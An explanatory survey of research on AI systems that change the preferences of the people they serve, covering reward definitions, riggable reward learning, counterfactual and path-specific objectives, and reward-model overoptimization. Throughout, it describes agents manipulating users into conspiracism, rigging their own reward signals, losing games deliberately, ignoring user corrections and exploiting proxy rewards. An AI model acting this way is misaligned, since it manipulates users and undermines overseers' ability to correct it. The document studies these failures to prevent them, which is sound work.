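Recommenders that maximise clicks over a long period come close to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's taste at that moment. The usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons is more like final reward, since people judge answers after reading them. Final reward makes some sense because people often judge better in hindsight, but it leaves out every objection they had beforehand. Even if the AI acts only once, converting Bob scores 100 by the standard he ends up with, while doing nothing scores 10. With Derek, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him a poet until the last step and then stop, so that he ends with his old ambition and approves of what happened.

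How well privileged reward works depends on which standard the designers choose. They might try to infer what a person would want if they were better informed and free of bias, but nobody has a reliable way to derive this from what biased people say and do. Optimizing for even a well-chosen standard could lead the person away from that standard, as it does with Derek.

With natural shifts reward, the AI gains nothing by converting ordinary Bob, and Bob can still change his mind as he would have without the AI. But if he would have become a conspiracist anyway, the AI will serve him conspiracies. It also gets no reward for helping people develop better standards than they would have reached alone. The constrained version also forbids the AI to influence standards at all. Since $\theta$ includes beliefs, this would make it hard for an AI tutor to teach anything. In most of the paper's examples,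 the best policy under this constraint is to do nothing.

An AI with a myopic reward doesn't convert ordinary Bob into a conspiracist, because the first step would reduce its reward by 100. But if Bob starts as a conspiracist, the AI keeps supplying him with conspiracy material. It also pushes Derek into poetry for the immediate reward.

These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would with real people. Carroll and colleagues also set the rewards by hand, using numbers that a learning method might plausibly produce.

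### A veto for every possible self

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow influence only when nobody could object to it, counting each of a person's possible selves as somebody. A policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable if every standard the person could reach rates it at least as highly as the default policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which is to do nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

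The AI must pick a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one standard and at least as good by the rest.

Suppose the AI could also show Bob a cooking video, which leaves him unchanged. Ordinary Bob scores the video at 20 and doing nothing at 10, while conspiracist Bob scores them at −90 and −100. Both prefer the video, so the AI may show it. If conspiracist Bob scored the video at −101 instead, the AI could not show it, even if Bob has never been a conspiracist and never becomes one, because $\Theta$ includes every standard that any policy could produce. A standard that Bob would hold only if he were manipulated can therefore rule out a harmless video.

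In the original example, ordinary Bob vetoes the conspiracies, so doing nothing is the only policy left. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. This isn't quite right, because the Pareto condition rules out inaction whenever something like the cooking video is available. But their practical complaint is fair, because the more selves a person could become, the more likely it is that one of them will object to any given useful policy.

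Giving each standard a weight would be less strict than giving each a veto. Philosophers face a similar question about individual choices. Cardiff University's *choosing for changing selves i* gives the example of someone deciding whether to become a parent, who expects parenthood to change their values. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), Richard Pettigrew's answer is to combine the values of one's past, present and expected future selves, with a weight for each.

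For Bob, let the conspiracist standard have weight $q$ and the ordinary one $1-q$. Showing conspiracies then scores $200q - 100$ per step, and doing nothing scores $10 - 110q$. Converting him scores higher if $q$ exceeds $110/310$, or about 35%. If the weights also depend on how long Bob spends as each self, the AI can raise $q$ by converting him early. Pettigrew's proposal is for people choosing for themselves, so it doesn't have to account for an outside optimizer that can raise its score by producing a self who is easy to please.

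### How far ahead the system plans

Researchers disagree about whether an AI should plan far ahead. Krueger and colleagues favoured short-sighted learners because they have less reason to cause a shift, but others found cases where a longer horizon removes an incentive. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these findings by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

Most obviously, longer training episodes make more kinds of influence possible. An AI that trains on 10-step episodes cannot carry out a 20-step plan for changing someone.

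A longer horizon also gives the later gains from influence more time to outweigh the initial loss. Converting Bob earns 110 points less than doing nothing on the first step and 90 more on each later step, so its total is higher from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where a person has two possible standards and the change is irreversible. If the person's long-run average real-time reward can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will have an incentive to cause the change once its horizon is long enough.

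A longer planning horizon can reveal delayed harms. Clickbait attracts users now but later makes them trust the recommendations less. An AI that looks one step ahead will always serve it to users who still trust the site, while one that looks further ahead will avoid it. YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly for this reason.

The same kind of influence can score better than doing nothing over some horizons and worse over others. In an example from the paper's appendix, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, until it eventually loses points again.

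| Horizon | Total from doing nothing | Total from influence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 5 | 4 |
| 6 steps | 6 | 10 |
| 15 steps | 15 | 19 |
| 16 steps | 16 | 15 |

Influence is optimal for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who checked only horizons of 5 and 20 would find no incentive for it. Lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait may also give the system enough time to learn how to make its users addicted.

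### Which changes are legitimate

The paper's most important example may be one that changes only the story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energetic, or leave her alone. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Energetic Diana scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she would want the nudges even when she is tired.

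The numbers are the same as in Bob's case, and the actions have the same effects, so any objective that depends only on the mathematics must recommend the same thing in both cases. But many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and would not want the other AI to convert Bob. Some would call the nudge paternalistic, because Diana has made it clear that she doesn't want it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if there is a correct answer in each case, the formal structure may not be enough to identify it.

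Carroll and colleagues accept the obvious reply that the model must have left out whatever makes the two cases different, but they doubt that designers could include everything relevant in practice. They suggest letting people score changes in their own standards directly, so Bob could object to the conversion as well as to the videos.

Nora Ammann's work suggests that the missing information is how the change comes about. Her workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Her forum post, *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, treats a change as illegitimate if something seriously impedes the person's ability to direct it and correct its course. For example, someone who goes to concerts hoping to learn to like jazz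 can stop at any time, but someone whom a cult drugs and pressures into loving jazz cannot, even if they both end up with the same tastes.

Bob's and Diana's models cannot represent this difference, because only the AI acts in them. Both people return to their old selves as soon as the AI does nothing, but the AI decides whether that happens. To apply Ammann's test, a model would need to include the person's own choices, such as whether Diana signed up for the trainer and whether she can switch it off. It would also need to show whether switching it off is still a real option for the energetic Diana, who no longer wants to.

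The test can't simply require that a change be reversible. Becoming a parent is irreversible, yet few people would call the resulting change in values illegitimate. It seems to matter that parents chose to have a child knowing it would change them, even if they couldn't know exactly how. A recommender's users have usually made no such choice.

Ammann worries in particular that AI assistants will simplify people's tastes, because simple tastes are easier to predict. An assistant might, for instance, lead someone to always order a burger and fries. A commenter who had worked on the natural-shifts idea replied that a system need not make people more predictable. It might score better if their tastes kept changing, as long as every taste was easy to satisfy. The commenter added that clickbait can make users harder to predict later. Ammann agreed that the pressure towards predictability comes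 partly from the way companies make money from predictions. The commenter also said that a company with entirely good intentions would still have to specify which changes are acceptable. Bob's example supports this, because the AI converts Bob to maximise his satisfaction, with no profit involved.

### Limiting influence without preventing change

Kanwal and Tran extend the dynamic-reward model on the assumption that AI will inevitably influence people. They divide preferences into four layers (momentary wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values) and model beliefs separately. The AI maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change the person. One of these limits is

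$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

where $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how far the layers recommend conflicting actions, $\gamma$ can give later conflict less weight, and $\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ is the most conflict allowed. This might help to justify nudging Diana, if the nudge brings her momentary wants into line with her longer-term goals. But it would not protect Bob from a thorough conversion, after which all his layers would agree.

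Another limit applies to how dissatisfied people are with the whole course of events when they look back from their final state. Conspiracist Bob would look back with approval, so this limit has the same flaw as final reward. Protection would have to come from the framework's other aims, which include preventing manipulation and keeping people's beliefs grounded in evidence. Those aims raise the question of legitimacy again, because designers would need to decide what counts as manipulation.

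Tomašev and colleagues study the opposite danger, in which personal assistants hold people's values back. In their model, $V$ is a user's values, $M$ is the assistant's model of those values, and $E$ is the set of values that would best suit current conditions. Without the terms for social influence and random exploration, the rules are

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(M_t - V_t) + w(E_t - V_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t$$

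Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull, $w$ is how fast the user learns from conditions, and $\lambda$ is how fast the assistant updates. If $E$ moves at a steady speed $v$, the user ends up trailing it by

$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With no assistant, the lag is $v/w$. If $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.3, the lag doubles. If the assistant updates a tenth as fast, the lag is 11 times as large as without it. If the assistant's model is frozen ($\lambda = 0$) and $w$ is 0.1, the user's values change a quarter as fast as conditions do, and the gap grows for as long as conditions keep changing. The assistant has no incentive to cause this lock-in, but does so by pulling users towards their past values.

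Users may not notice. In the model, they rely on an assistant more when $M$ is close to $V$, which can happen while both are far from $E$. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They conclude that alignment of a fixed strength risks lock-in and that more adaptive alignment would reduce the risk.

That conclusion depends on two features of the model. First, the model assumes that some set of values suits each period best and counts any distance from it as a loss, although Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting one's society can be a moral duty. Second, their assistant never plans ahead, so it cannot convert anyone as Bob's AI does. An assistant that tracked its users closely and also maximised their future satisfaction would be using real-time reward. It would have an incentive to change its users, so fast updating remedies lock-in but does not prevent manipulation.

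People's moral judgements also change from day to day without any AI. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 choices within about two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same choice 6–20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several factors in their favour.

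Some participants came to use fewer factors over time, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow the earlier answer, the later one, both or neither. That depends on why the answer changed. If a person's answers vary at random, a developer can average several of them. The later answer is better if the person thought about the case and changed their mind, but the earlier one is better if they later got tired and took shortcuts. A developer can't tell which happened from the choices alone. These fluctuations also make an AI's influence harder to detect, because some people would give different answers after using it even if it had no effect on them.

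## Keeping the learned value independent of the agent's actions

Even if developers can't say which of a person's standards is best, they may be able to stop an AI from benefiting from changing those standards. They could have the AI learn a value only from facts that its actions cannot alter. Or they could accept that it will influence people, but not reward it for anything it gains that way.

### A child who asks for career advice

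*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to maximise while they act. Its main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to aim for. The parent's answer determines the child's reward function, which is $R_B$ for "banker" and $R_D$ for "doctor". Banking is easier to succeed in, so a child with $R_B$ gets a reward of 10 and a child with $R_D$ gets 1.

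Whether the child is really learning anything depends on what the parents would say.

| What the child knows beforehand | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but not which career they favour | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Nothing, and the parents' answers are unrelated | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
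| The mother favours banking and the father medicine | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

A learning process is riggable if the agent can change its expected result by its choice of actions. A child who knows that the parents disagree chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, and will ask the mother because banking pays more. To state this exactly, let $P(h \mid \pi)$ be the chance that policy $\pi$ leads to the complete history $h$, and $P(R \mid h)$ the chance that the process then settles on reward function $R$. The process is unriggable if the average reward function

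$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$$

is the same for every policy, from the start and from any later point. When each parent is equally likely to give either answer, the average is half $R_B$ and half $R_D$, whichever parent the child asks.

An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. Some fact about the world must determine the right reward function, and the agent's experience may only reveal that fact. If $\mu$ stands for a way the world might be, then

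$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The agent's actions affect how much it finds out about $\mu$, but they don't appear in $P(R \mid \mu)$. This condition holds when the parents are sure to agree, but not when their answers are unrelated. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", though the child doesn't know it. Asking the mother would make the child certain of $R_B$, and asking the father would make the child certain of $R_D$, so both would have to be the right reward function in the same world.

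### Losing at chess on purpose

An agent can exploit a process that is unriggable but influenceable. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to be rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. The agent will make the swap because losing a game of chess deliberately is much easier than winning one.

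Armstrong's post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains that such processes also generally become riggable if the agent can gain extra information. For example, if a child whose parents' answers are independent overheard both in advance, it could become a banker whenever at least one parent favoured banking. This would raise the chance of banking from 50% to 75%.

The "almost" in the post's title refers to a theorem that, if the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has the same expected results as some uninfluenceable one. The uninfluenceable process can be peculiar. For the child with unrelated parents, it includes values such as $\frac{3}{2}R_B - \frac{1}{2}R_D$, which neither parent suggested. It also leads to the same behaviour as the unriggable process, so an agent with an uninfluenceable process could still lose at chess on purpose. The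 learned value therefore has to depend on the right facts as well as being independent of the agent's actions.

Worse, a riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that scores lower than an alternative under every reward function it might learn. Suppose again that the child knows the mother favours banking and the father medicine, and that asking the mother now loses the child one point under either reward function. Under $R_B$, asking the mother earns 9 and asking the father earns 10. Under $R_D$, they earn 0 and 1. Asking the father is better under both, but a child who asks the mother learns $R_B$ and scores 9, while one who asks the father learns $R_D$ and scores 1, so the child asks the mother.

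Armstrong and colleagues call it sacrificing reward with certainty when the agent's best policy is certain to do worse than another policy by every candidate reward function. Their theorem involves relabelling the candidates, which means replacing each with another while keeping mixtures intact, so that a half-and-half mixture of two old candidates becomes the same mixture of the new ones. They prove that an unriggable process never leads to this sacrifice, however the candidates are relabelled. A riggable process may not lead to it with the original candidates, but always does under some relabelling. If an agent with a riggable process behaves sensibly, that is because of the particular candidates it is choosing between, and it might not do so with different ones.

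### What the envelope would have said

Suppose someone tells an agent to maximise the reward function that was in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change what was there. If the instruction instead refers to what will be in the envelope in an hour, the agent can write its own reward function and put it in. Armstrong and colleagues propose telling the agent to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put a note in the envelope, but that note isn't evidence of what would have been there otherwise.

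The same trick makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy $\bar\pi$, such as staying switched off, and the agent estimates what the original process would have concluded under that policy:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \bar\pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h)$$

The agent's actual policy doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no action can change the answer. (The natural-shifts objective treats Bob's tastes in a similar way.)

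Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a grid of 12 squares. A pile of money is one step north of the agent's starting square, a stethoscope is one step south, the father is one step west and the mother is two steps east. The money is worth 10 by $R_B$, the stethoscope is worth 1 by $R_D$, and every step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. A standard agent takes its reward function from the first parent it reaches, and until then uses an equal mixture of $R_B$ and $R_D$. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so its reward function is whatever she would say. The designers also counted her answer as correct.

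| What the parents would say | Agent | What it learns to do | Score by its own reckoning | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Standard | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| | Counterfactual | Takes the money at once | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Standard | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| | Counterfactual | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 | 0.9 |
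| Unrelated answers, unknown to the agent | Standard | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| | Counterfactual | Asks the mother and obeys | 5.0 | 5.0 |

When the standard agent knows that the parents disagree, it also knows what the mother will say. But its reward function becomes $R_B$ only after she says it, so the agent takes four extra steps to ask a question whose answer it already knows. When it knows both parents would say "doctor", it avoids them. Until it asks, it values the money at half of 10, which gives it a nominal score of 4.9. Under the reward function it knows they would have given it, it has earned nothing and incurred the penalty for one step. When it doesn't know the answers, it asks the father because he is nearer, and pursues the wrong career whenever the parents disagree.

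These results illustrate the theory well, but they depend on the decision to treat the mother as correct. If the default policy had been to walk to the father, the counterfactual agent would have taken the stethoscope in the first case, and the standard agent's true score in the last case would have been 5.2. So although the child can no longer choose its career by choosing which parent to ask, the designer can choose it by setting the default policy.

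An uninfluenceable agent may still use bad methods to learn what its user wants. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that it has a reason to learn this sooner, and might forcefully interrogate the user to do so.

### Cutting a path out of the score

The envelope protects the agent's reward function. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the protection to anything in the world that an agent should not use as a means to an end. The paper calls part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate manipulation. A person's political beliefs, for example, can be delicate because designers may have no ethical ranking of beliefs to put into a reward function, and may think it wrong to write one. A market price can be delicate because the law may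 forbid anyone to steer it.

Farquhar and colleagues represent the problem as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. For a news feed, the chain might be

$$\text{recommendation} \to \text{reader's opinions} \to \text{clicks}$$

The diagram allows an incentive to control the opinions exactly when an unbroken chain of arrows runs from the agent's action, through the opinions, to its reward. A path-specific objective cuts the arrows by which the action could affect the delicate part. If $a$ is an action the agent is considering, $\bar a$ a default action and $Z_{\bar a}$ the course the delicate part would take after the default action, then the agent maximises

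$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

instead of $U(a, Z_a)$. The arrows disappear only from this calculation. In the world itself, recommendations still affect opinions, but the feed's score no longer rises when they do.

In the paper's main example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the robot can barge them into the river. To check the robots' behaviour, Farquhar and colleagues also calculated an "oracle" score that subtracts 11 for barging.

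| Robot | What it does | Reward | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long way | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific robot evaluates every plan as if the person will stay on the path. The short way therefore always looks blocked, and the robot gains nothing by barging. But if the error-prone robot accidentally knocks the person into the river, it observes that the path is now clear and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable. However, the robot has no incentive to help the person out of the river, because it gets no credit for anything it achieves by moving them.

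Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a simple penalty for barging would have worked here, but their method is meant for cases where nobody can write the penalty. It also covers several earlier proposals. The envelope, for example, is a path-specific objective in which the reward function itself is delicate. The same kind of diagram applies to MONA, the short-sighted training method. Farquhar and colleagues later proved that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to control any later state or reward.

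The assistant's incentives depend on which part of the world the designers treat as delicate. In the care home, suppose they score the assistant on the doctor's verdicts and treat the doctor's standard as delicate. The assistant can then raise its score by curing residents but not by changing what the doctor means by "well". If they instead score it on smiles and treat the smiles as delicate, no action can raise its score, so it has no reason to cure anyone.

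In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) ran into this problem in a small game. One player sees a number and sends a message to another, who bets on what the number is. The sender usually gains from a correct bet, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong one. Cutting the path from the message to the bet removed the incentive to tell the truth as well as the incentive to lie, so the sender learned nothing. In a second game, where the sender could also earn something without influencing the other player, the same method produced honest behaviour. The researchers got better results by testing each new policy for deception and rejecting those that failed. This preserved honest messages, but it required a definition of deception, a safe policy to start from and a game small enough to check exhaustively.

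A path-specific objective therefore cannot distinguish teaching from manipulation if both work by changing the same beliefs.

### The news feed again

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed. They ran 20 copies of the environment for 2,000 steps and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. They treated readers' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate, reasoning that a site may fairly earn loyalty by giving good service.

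As in the original simulation, population-based training selected among the recommenders, here every ten steps. The path-specific objective changed the score used for this selection. A recommender now got credit for how well its choices would have suited readers whose interests had developed without its influence. The designers estimated those interests in three ways:

- They kept the interests that readers had at the start.
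- They simulated how interests would have changed if the feed had recommended articles at random.
- They assumed that each reader's favourite topic became slightly more of a favourite at every step.

All three versions reduced the change in readers' interests by similar amounts, though the one based on random recommendations did slightly better. The recommenders' accuracy and the change in loyalty stayed about the same as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping looked better at first because it slowed learning, but it eventually led to more change in interests.

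Readers' interests still changed under every method. Even a recommender that chose at random changed them somewhat. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows a reader the same topic, which changes the reader's interests faster, whether or not the recommender benefits from the change.

For this reason, the method also needs the delicate part to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a part that is both delicate and stable to a puzzle box that opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if used as a mallet. They know of no general way to prove that something is stable, though a single example can prove that it is unstable. Cutting the path can leave in place what *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) calls an "impact incentive", a broader category that includes predictable side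 effects.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions. That is more plausible for a small website than for a system that nearly everyone uses. The side effects of such a widely used system could all push the same way, as language models' revisions of student essays did in Abdulhai and colleagues' study.

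### A world that nobody can observe

To use a path-specific objective, designers have to know what would happen if an action had some of its effects but not others. Suppose an article keeps a reader on the site longer. The longer visit leads to more clicks, which should count toward the objective, but also exposes the reader to more articles that change their opinions, which should not. To measure the effect on clicks alone, an experimenter would need the same reader to stay longer for the purpose of clicking and leave at the usual time for the purpose of forming opinions.

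Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem by Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl, which implies that experiments can't identify path-specific effects beyond a single time step. In a simulation, designers can calculate these effects by rerunning events with the same random numbers. With real readers, they have to decide which variables and arrows belong in the causal diagram and rely on assumptions they can't fully test.

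The AI may then fill the gap in a way that defeats the purpose. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) gives the example of a mobile game that makes money by selling weapons, including a cheap longsword and an expensive mace that are equally good. If the AI matches a new player against an expert with the mace, the player loses, overrates the mace and buys one. To stop this, the designers tell the AI to predict what the player would buy if the player's opinion of the weapons had not changed.

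Watching the expert also teaches the player how to use a mace. In the AI's data, the players who come to overrate the mace are always the ones who have learned to use it. The data fit two explanations equally well, that players buy the mace because they overrate it or because they know how to use it. If the AI adopts the second explanation, holding the player's opinion fixed won't change its predictions, and it will keep matching new players against experts with maces. This is the same problem as the tanks and the cloudy weather, but here the designers can't solve it by collecting the missing cases if players never learn one thing without the other. If a few unusual players do, such as an artist who buys the mace for its looks, the AI may base its treatment of everyone on them.

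One of the method's developers replied that an AI with no incentive to control something can still affect it through side effects. Armstrong answered that the danger goes beyond side effects, because the AI can learn to behave as if it were manipulating players on purpose.

The cut works in some cases. A commenter on the same post imagines a feed that suggests five articles, one at a time, to a reader who leaves after declining one. The reader has a 50% chance of accepting each cat article. The chance for the first panda article is only 40%, but anyone who reads it becomes fascinated and accepts all the rest. Five cat articles produce 0.97 clicks on average and five panda articles produce 2, so an ordinary agent shows the panda articles and creates panda enthusiasts. With the path cut, the agent assumes that every panda article has a 40% chance, so it expects only 0.66 clicks from them and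 shows the cat articles. This agent needs an accurate model of the reader's original opinions. The commenter notes that the agent could get one by learning from only one article per reader, but this would throw away most of the data.

### Choosing the default

Even an agent with perfect knowledge of cause and effect would need someone to choose its default policy. Kanwal and Tran argue that the right comparison depends on the setting, although doing nothing is the obvious choice. They suggest comparing a teaching AI's influence with a human tutor's. They would also limit how far a system may shift a person's preferences, in a single step and in total.

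A world in which nobody had switched on a widely used AI product may still contain AI influence. If a company had not released its chatbot, many of its users would have turned to a competitor's. The default world then includes whatever effect the competitor's chatbot would have had on their opinions.

The starting point of the comparison matters too. Jessica Taylor formalised an early version of the method, based on an idea of Chris Olah's, in *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. Another researcher showed in a comment on the post that such an agent can also ignore useful evidence. Suppose a coin toss determines whether someone will press a button, and the agent sees how the coin landed. A paperclip is worth 2 if the person presses the button, a staple is worth 1 if not, and anything else is worth nothing. An agent that used the coin to choose between them would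 earn 1.5 on average. But this agent must ignore everything that works through the button, so it treats a press as 50% likely whatever the coin shows. It always makes paperclips and earns 1 on average. Similarly, an agent designed to ignore its effect on people's opinions might also ignore signs that they were about to object.

Recalculating the default from the present state, as the barging robot does, avoids this. But any influence the agent has already had becomes part of its starting point. If it turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist as a side effect, it would then serve him conspiracy theories, just as the error-prone robot takes the short way once the person is in the river. Calculating the default from the day of deployment would prevent that, but the agent would have to predict an alternative history that grows more distant over time. This default would also ignore anything Bob had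 learned through using the agent, including things he was glad to know.

### Cases that the other world lacks

People in the world without the agent judge only the cases that exist there. If nobody had brought the assistant into the care home, the doctor would never have examined a resident whom a machine had coaxed into smiling. The counterfactual doctor's standard is free of the assistant's influence, but it comes from ordinary residents, and the assistant has to apply it to residents it has changed. A standard based on examination may still work for something like pneumonia. But if an agent creates a case as new as Terri Schiavo's once was, the judgments from the world without the agent may not cover it.

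People could supply the missing judgements later, but this conflicts with fixing the learning process in advance. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The agent's behaviour affects whether and how people modify the process, so the expected result depends on what the agent does.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes the opposite problem, in which a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction because its user would not have made it under the default policy. These may be the most important corrections, since users often object to something an agent has done. If the care home's assistant starts coaxing smiles and the staff tell it that coaxed smiles don't count, it could ignore them on the grounds that they would never have said so if it had stayed switched off.

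The paper's remedy is to let users replace the learning process with one that follows their current instructions, and to have the agent plan as if this will never happen. The agent then has no reason to resist or cause the replacement, provided that its reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. After the replacement, though, the agent follows instructions that its side effects may already have shaped. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for MONA, which turns back into ordinary reinforcement learning as the overseer's approval depends more on actual outcomes.

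Armstrong and colleagues hope that researchers will find compromise processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to change. They also point out that if a process consists of asking a parent, somebody has to define "asking" and "parent". *learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces their paper, says that early symbolic AI failed partly because naming a token did not define anything. If the agent learns these definitions from examples, they have the same weakness as learned concepts like "well" or "happy". An agent that can't change what its parents would say might still build something that it classifies as a parent and that says "banker".

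## Staying near familiar cases and asking about strange ones

An agent that kept to ordinary actions would not build a fake parent to say "banker", even if it had learned badly what a parent is. Developers can therefore leave a learned concept as it is and limit how far the agent moves from the cases it learned the concept from. They can also have the agent ask people about cases its examples don't settle.

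### How training moves away from the examples

A reward model usually learns from people's comparisons of answers from an early version of the chatbot. Training the chatbot against the reward model then makes high-scoring answers more common, including kinds that were rare or absent in those comparisons. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that reward hacking, where the score rises but the answers get no better, worsens as the chatbot drifts from the reward model's training data.

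Researchers usually measure this drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi_0$ is the chatbot before training and $\pi$ is the chatbot afterwards, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

This divergence is the average, over the trained chatbot's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability after training divided by its probability before. If every answer the chatbot now gives is 100 times as likely as before, the divergence is $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

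The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the chatbot writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The divergence is then $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 3.6 nats for 100 answers and 10 nats for 60,000.

### The overoptimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured in 2022 what happens as the divergence grows. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for people. Its choices between pairs of answers trained smaller "proxy" models. Gao and his co-authors then optimized a chatbot against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score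 followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

for best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning respectively. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the early gain and the later loss, and each method has its own values. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, for instance, the peak would come at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

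Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimization, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one's. The simple model with independent, normally distributed errors does not describe these proxies, because in that model the true goal keeps rising with the proxy score, and here the gold score fell.

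Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. With a divergence budget of $K$, the gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

The limit from $K$ assumes that the gold scores of the original chatbot's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A standard inequality then bounds the gain by $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$, and the smallest bound, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, occurs at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$. The limit from $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers. If the answers' scores are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other answer, and the best of $2M$ answers scores only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above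 average.

The main experiment trained proxies on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. A curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. The peak therefore rises slowly with more data. In the theory, if every answer is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37%. The budget worth using grows with $\log M$, so doubling it requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

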